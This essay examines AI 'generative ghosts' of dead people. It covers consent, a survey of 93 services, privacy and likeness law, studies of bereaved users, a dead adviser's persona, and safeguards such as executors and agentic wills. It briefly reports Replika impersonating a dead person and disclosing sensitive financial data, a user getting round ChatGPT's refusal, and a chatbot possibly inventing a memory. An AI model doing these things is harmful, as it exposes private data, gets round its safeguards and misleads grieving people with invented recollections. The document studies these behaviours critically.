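Morris and Brubaker (2024) use the term "generative ghosts" for AI systems that represent a dead person and can produce new content in character. Such a system could comment on an election held after the person died. By contrast, the chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his father, Fred, answers only with exact quotations from material Fred left behind.

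Morris and Brubaker map out the choices a designer has to make. Some of these, such as who creates the ghost, change what the person would have to agree to. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with the company Eternos to make his own. Joshua Barbeau used the service Project December to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death, and no public record shows that she had agreed to it. A ghost can also begin as a living person's assistant. If the twin that drafts Maya's emails went on answering them after her death, it would be doing so under permission she gave for help at work.

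Another choice is whether the ghost stays fixed or changes over time. A ghost of a dead child could remain six years old, or it could "age" and develop interests the child never had. A ghost may also learn about later events, such as a family wedding. The more a ghost changes, the less the person it represents could have known about what they were permitting.

The third choice is whether the ghost can act. Morris and Brubaker imagine a novelist's ghost that keeps writing books to earn money for the family, and another that helps settle a dispute over a will. Mistakes by such ghosts would cost living people money as well as misrepresent the dead.

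Social networks already hold much of the material needed to build an AI version of a dead user. In December 2025, Meta received a patent on using a language model to simulate a user who is away from a social network or has died. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had no plans to move forward with this example. In 2020, Microsoft had received a patent for a chatbot modelled on a specific person. Companies patent many things they never build, but if a network did build such a system, a user's years of posting to friends would not give it permission to keep posting as them after they died.

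### What 93 services tell the public

In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what outsiders can learn about permission from a service's public pages. They found 93 systems through a fixed set of web searches, app stores, product directories and earlier research, stopping when further candidates were duplicates or didn't meet their criteria. Of these, 53 represent dead people, 17 represent dead pets, and 23 are tools that copy a voice, likeness or personality and could later be used for the dead.

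Information counted as "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous, generic or dependent on the requester, so that a reader couldn't confidently work out what would happen. Of the 53 systems that represent dead people, 51 had thin information about consent or authority, 49 about how to object, and 45 about deletion or export.

Of the 53, 24 are static memorial pages, which don't hold conversations. All 24 had thin information about consent, as did 27 of the other 29, so leaving out the static pages hardly changes the first result.

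The third figure combines deletion and export, so it is easy to misread. Of all 93 systems, 69 described some way to delete an account or its data, but only 15 offered a clear way to export the data. A family that wants to close a chatbot may therefore have to give up recordings it can't replace.

Shi and DiFranzo didn't open accounts or send any requests, so they may have missed safeguards that customers see after signing up. One person did most of the coding, and the searches were mainly in English, so the figures describe only these 93 systems. But a woman who objects to her brother's chatbot of their mother has no account with the service. She may have only the public pages to consult, and these mostly explain how to create a ghost. Only 11 of the 93 systems had a clearly described process for reporting impersonation or having something taken down. The others had a general report form,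 an email address or nothing visible.

### Which laws protect the dead

Privacy law seldom requires these services to do more. Under Recital 27, the GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules. If Ines died, her right under the GDPR to withdraw consent would end. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reports a similar gap in privacy laws in California and Brazil. It also notes that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which seems to leave out the dead, although the Act's broader duties to disclose AI-generated content may still apply.

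Some of a dead person's data may remain protected because it also concerns someone living. If a dead woman's messages mention a friend's divorce, the friend still has rights over information about herself. The friend might be able to have that passage removed, but this wouldn't give her a say over the rest of the AI version.

Laws on likeness and reputation offer more protection. California's AB 1836 restricts digital replicas of dead people in certain expressive works. In China, Article 994 of the Civil Code lets close relatives act to protect a dead person's name, likeness, reputation and other interests. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) report in *His Name, Their Judgment* that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI uses that infringe these interests, and on what providers must do once someone notifies them.

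These rules suit cases like the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang's. In 2024, an AI video of him greeting his fans spread online. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the video to be removed. The rules are less useful when the family makes the ghost, because the relatives who could complain on the dead person's behalf are the ones using it. Harbinja and colleagues have proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which would let people refuse in advance. Someone other than the people likely to make the ghost would have to enforce it.

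Where no law applies, each company's rules matter more. In a small preliminary test by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person but indicated that someone with access to a dead user's account could delete the chat history without proof of death. Replika, a companion app, agreed to impersonate the person and disclosed sensitive personal and financial information.

### Relatives who correct the dead

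After a person dies, they can no longer give the system feedback, but the people who talk to it still do. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a chatbot of a dead relative, friend or public figure for at least a month. Most used general assistants such as Doubao. One had recreated a friend with ChatGPT, which suggests that its refusal in the test above is not hard to bypass.

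These users shaped their ghosts from the start. One woman told hers about her grandmother's kindness, illnesses and youthful regrets, but left out anything that might shame the family. When another woman's chatbot didn't sound like her father, she corrected it towards the real man by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." But she also said that she was gradually forgetting how stern and stubborn he could be, because she didn't want him to be like that. Other users explained away mistakes. One man decided that his uncle's ghost forgot things because his uncle had been old.

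Suppose a ghost starts with 200 messages that a father wrote, 40 of them stern. Over a year it writes 1,800 gentle replies, and his daughter corrects it whenever it sounds harsh. If the system treats the replies she accepted as further examples of how he spoke, the share of stern messages falls from 20% to 2%. Averaging then lets the daughter's wishes gradually outweigh everything her father wrote, whereas in earlier cases it made it hard for a living user to change the system's view of them.

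Users may be trying to make an AI version of a dead person feel right, rather than make it more accurate. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people talk to two versions of someone they had lost, one that spoke as the person and one that spoke about them, for about 20 minutes each. Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than about whether its facts were correct. The AI version of one man's stepfather got the stepfather's background right, but a single greeting he would never have used spoiled the conversation. The study was small, and a researcher checked every GPT-4 reply before sending it. It covered only first encounters, so it can't show what people would reward after a year.

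AI versions of the dead can also change the memories people use to correct them. The woman who had protected her family's reputation showed her AI grandmother an old photo. The chatbot described a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. Afterwards, she couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had invented it. If the chatbot invented the story and she later accepts it as true, her agreement will look like independent confirmation.

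People have long idealised the dead, and many speak to them at a graveside or write them letters. Most of Li and Lan's participants found talking to AI versions of the dead a relief, though many were wary of relying on them too much. Continuous consent works fairly well for these mourners, since they know they are talking to software and can correct it or stop. But their consent covers only their own use. If a daughter makes the AI version of her father gentler than he was, he has not agreed to the change, and her brother, who remembers him as he was, may object.

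### New advice from a dead expert

When a ghost has a public role, people who never knew the person may also shape what it says. Zhang Xuefeng, who advised Chinese families on choosing universities and degrees, died on 24 March 2026. Independent developers soon released instructions that make a language model give advice in his style, based on his public books, interviews and speeches. Shi and DiFranzo analysed 115 posts about these personas on the social platform Xiaohongshu and a sample of the comments.

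One post said the persona had helped a family that knew little about university admissions. The applicant's older sibling bought nearly 600 scanned pages of current plans and past records, and used a coding agent to extract the figures. The Zhang persona provided ways of thinking about the choice, such as weighing tuition fees against the consequences of a wrong choice. The family found courses it hadn't considered, checked them against the student's interests, and left the final decision to the student. The sibling also found errors in the data, so much of the useful work came from people checking the output.

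Defenders of the personas argued that a free tool helps families who can't afford professional advice. Zhang's own service was expensive, with packages listed at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan in 2024. One commenter asked how the persona differed from someone studying Zhang's books and then advising others. Someone who does that gives advice under their own name and can be held responsible for it. A developer could likewise offer an admissions assistant based on Zhang's published principles, without claiming to speak as him. It would probably attract fewer users, because much of the persona's appeal seems to come from his name.

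Admissions rules and job prospects change, and one commenter expected the persona to be obsolete within "one or two years". The creator of one version proposed to keep it current by collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. This might improve the advice, but Zhang would then appear to give advice that came from other people. Somebody else would be deciding that he had changed his mind, and he could not explain the change as a living adviser could.

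Zhang also can't refuse particular tasks. Several posts warned about videos that used an AI version of him to predict essay questions in the national university entrance exam, which is a different task from comparing degree courses. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that permission needs a scope and a duration, because a person may agree to be reconstructed without agreeing to a particular task or to indefinite service. Their evidence comes from one platform and can't show how many families used the personas or how well the advice turned out.

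### Consent in advance, as in a will

The best case for allowing ghosts rests on people like Bommer, who knew he was dying, recorded 300 phrases so that Eternos could copy his voice, answered questions about his life and views, and discussed the project publicly. The law lets people decide who will inherit their houses, so it would be strange to ignore what they want done with their voices. Bommer's wife was unsure whether she would use the system, but his choice didn't oblige her to. A private ghost that relatives are free to ignore imposes little on anyone, and banning it would override a wish that the person had carefully considered.

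But a will mostly disposes of things that already exist, whereas a generative ghost says things nobody has said before. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) gives the example of someone who would be happy for their family to read their diary after their death, but wouldn't want an AI to use it to generate new statements in their name. Even a person who agrees to new statements can't read them first, because the AI generates them after the person has died.

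People often authorise decisions they can't foresee. A will, for example, may set up a trust and let the trustee decide how to spend the money for decades. This is a good argument for letting an AI act on a dead person's behalf, but a weaker one for letting it speak as them. A trustee signs her own name, and the beneficiaries can take her to court. When an AI version of a dead person says "I forgive you", it attributes that act of forgiveness to someone who never performed it.

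Prior consent can therefore make it acceptable to run a ghost without making its statements the person's own. This matters more the further the ghost goes beyond what the person actually said. James Vlahos built his "Dadbot" from about twelve hour-long interviews with his dying father, John, and it answered mainly with material from those interviews, including recordings. When it had no answer, it sometimes failed visibly. A fluent system would give a plausible answer instead, and the family might not notice that John had never discussed the subject.

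It also matters who hears an AI version of a dead person. In 2025, an Arizona court heard a statement from an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road-rage incident, at the sentencing of the man who killed him. Pelkey's family had made the avatar, which spoke forgivingly to the killer, and the judge said he loved it. The relatives may have known Pelkey well enough to judge what he would have felt. But they could have told the court this in their own names, and then everyone would have heard it as their belief about him.

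### Ways to limit a ghost

Each of the main proposed safeguards deals with a different part of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit permission in life | Ghosts of people who never agreed | Statements and uses the person didn't foresee |
| Fixed cutoff | Gradual change through new material or relatives' corrections | New statements based on old material, and outdated advice |
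| Expiry date | Indefinite use | Misuse before that date |
| Executor who can stop the system | Continued harm that nobody foresaw | An executor who ignores the person's wishes or profits from the ghost |
| Agentic will, rehearsed in life | Instructions that the person never saw in action | Situations and models that didn't exist at the rehearsal |

Permission has to come first, because the other safeguards can't provide it. Spitale and Germani would also require the survivor's consent and make the family or estate responsible for caring for the ghost. A fixed cutoff would protect the father in the earlier example only if it applied to his daughter's corrections as well as to news. The system could still store her corrections as notes under her name, so her brother could see which parts came from her.

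The right expiry date depends on the ghost's purpose. Morris and Brubaker suggest short lives for ghosts that help with early grief or with settling an estate, and longer ones for archives and education. Ending a ghost can hurt people who have become attached to it, which Morris and Brubaker call a "second death". An ending that everyone knows about in advance is kinder than a sudden one caused by a company's bankruptcy, especially if the family can keep the original recordings. Morris and Brubaker also suggest an emergency override in case someone hacks the ghost or its creator designed it to harass the living.

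The agentic will is the most elaborate proposal. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes an AI agent that would start work after witnesses confirmed a person's death and would have money to pay for its own computing. It would run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, so that no relative or company could rewrite its instructions. The design is speculative, and although people can draft and test wills on a website, the researchers have never activated one.

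An AI interviewer first asks the person what the agent may say, whom it may talk to, what money it may use and how long it may run. The person then talks to a simulation of the agent and watches it deal with a grieving relative, an impersonator or an unexpected request. They can return weeks later and rewrite any instruction that worked badly. Until they die, they know what the system will do with their instructions and can see whether a correction changes its behaviour. This is much closer to continuous consent than signing a form. The instructions become fixed when the person dies, and any sign of life overrides a claim that they have died.

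The rehearsal has two weaknesses. The design lets the agent move to newer models, with the original will as its constitution, but a new model may interpret the same sentence differently than the model the person tested. Keeping the old model would avoid this, though its knowledge would go out of date, as Zhang's has. The person's instructions also can't control how others respond to the agent. Some Christian participants told their agents to speak about them and never as them. Yet in Manning and colleagues' study, people often began calling the ghost "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it introduced itself as someone speaking about their grandparent.

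Hu and Long acknowledge that an executor nobody can overrule is also dangerous. Their agent would stop only under terms the person had accepted in life, such as a decision by descendants or a court. Lawyers have long worried about the dead controlling the living, and rules against perpetual trusts limit how long that control can last. Human executors also adapt or disobey instructions. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, whereas an agent that faithfully followed Kafka's instructions would have burned it.

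Brod gave readers a great novel by overriding Kafka's wishes, so he is a poor model for an executor who is supposed to protect the dead person's consent. It would be safer to let the executor limit the ghost's powers or shut it down, but never extend what it can do. Relatives may be upset by a mistaken shutdown, but they can restart the ghost if the executor has kept a copy. Extending its powers by mistake attributes words to someone who can't retract them. The executor also shouldn't earn money from the ghost. If she can't tell whether the dead man would have accepted a new use, she can switch the ghost off and give the family his recordings, which contain only what he said.
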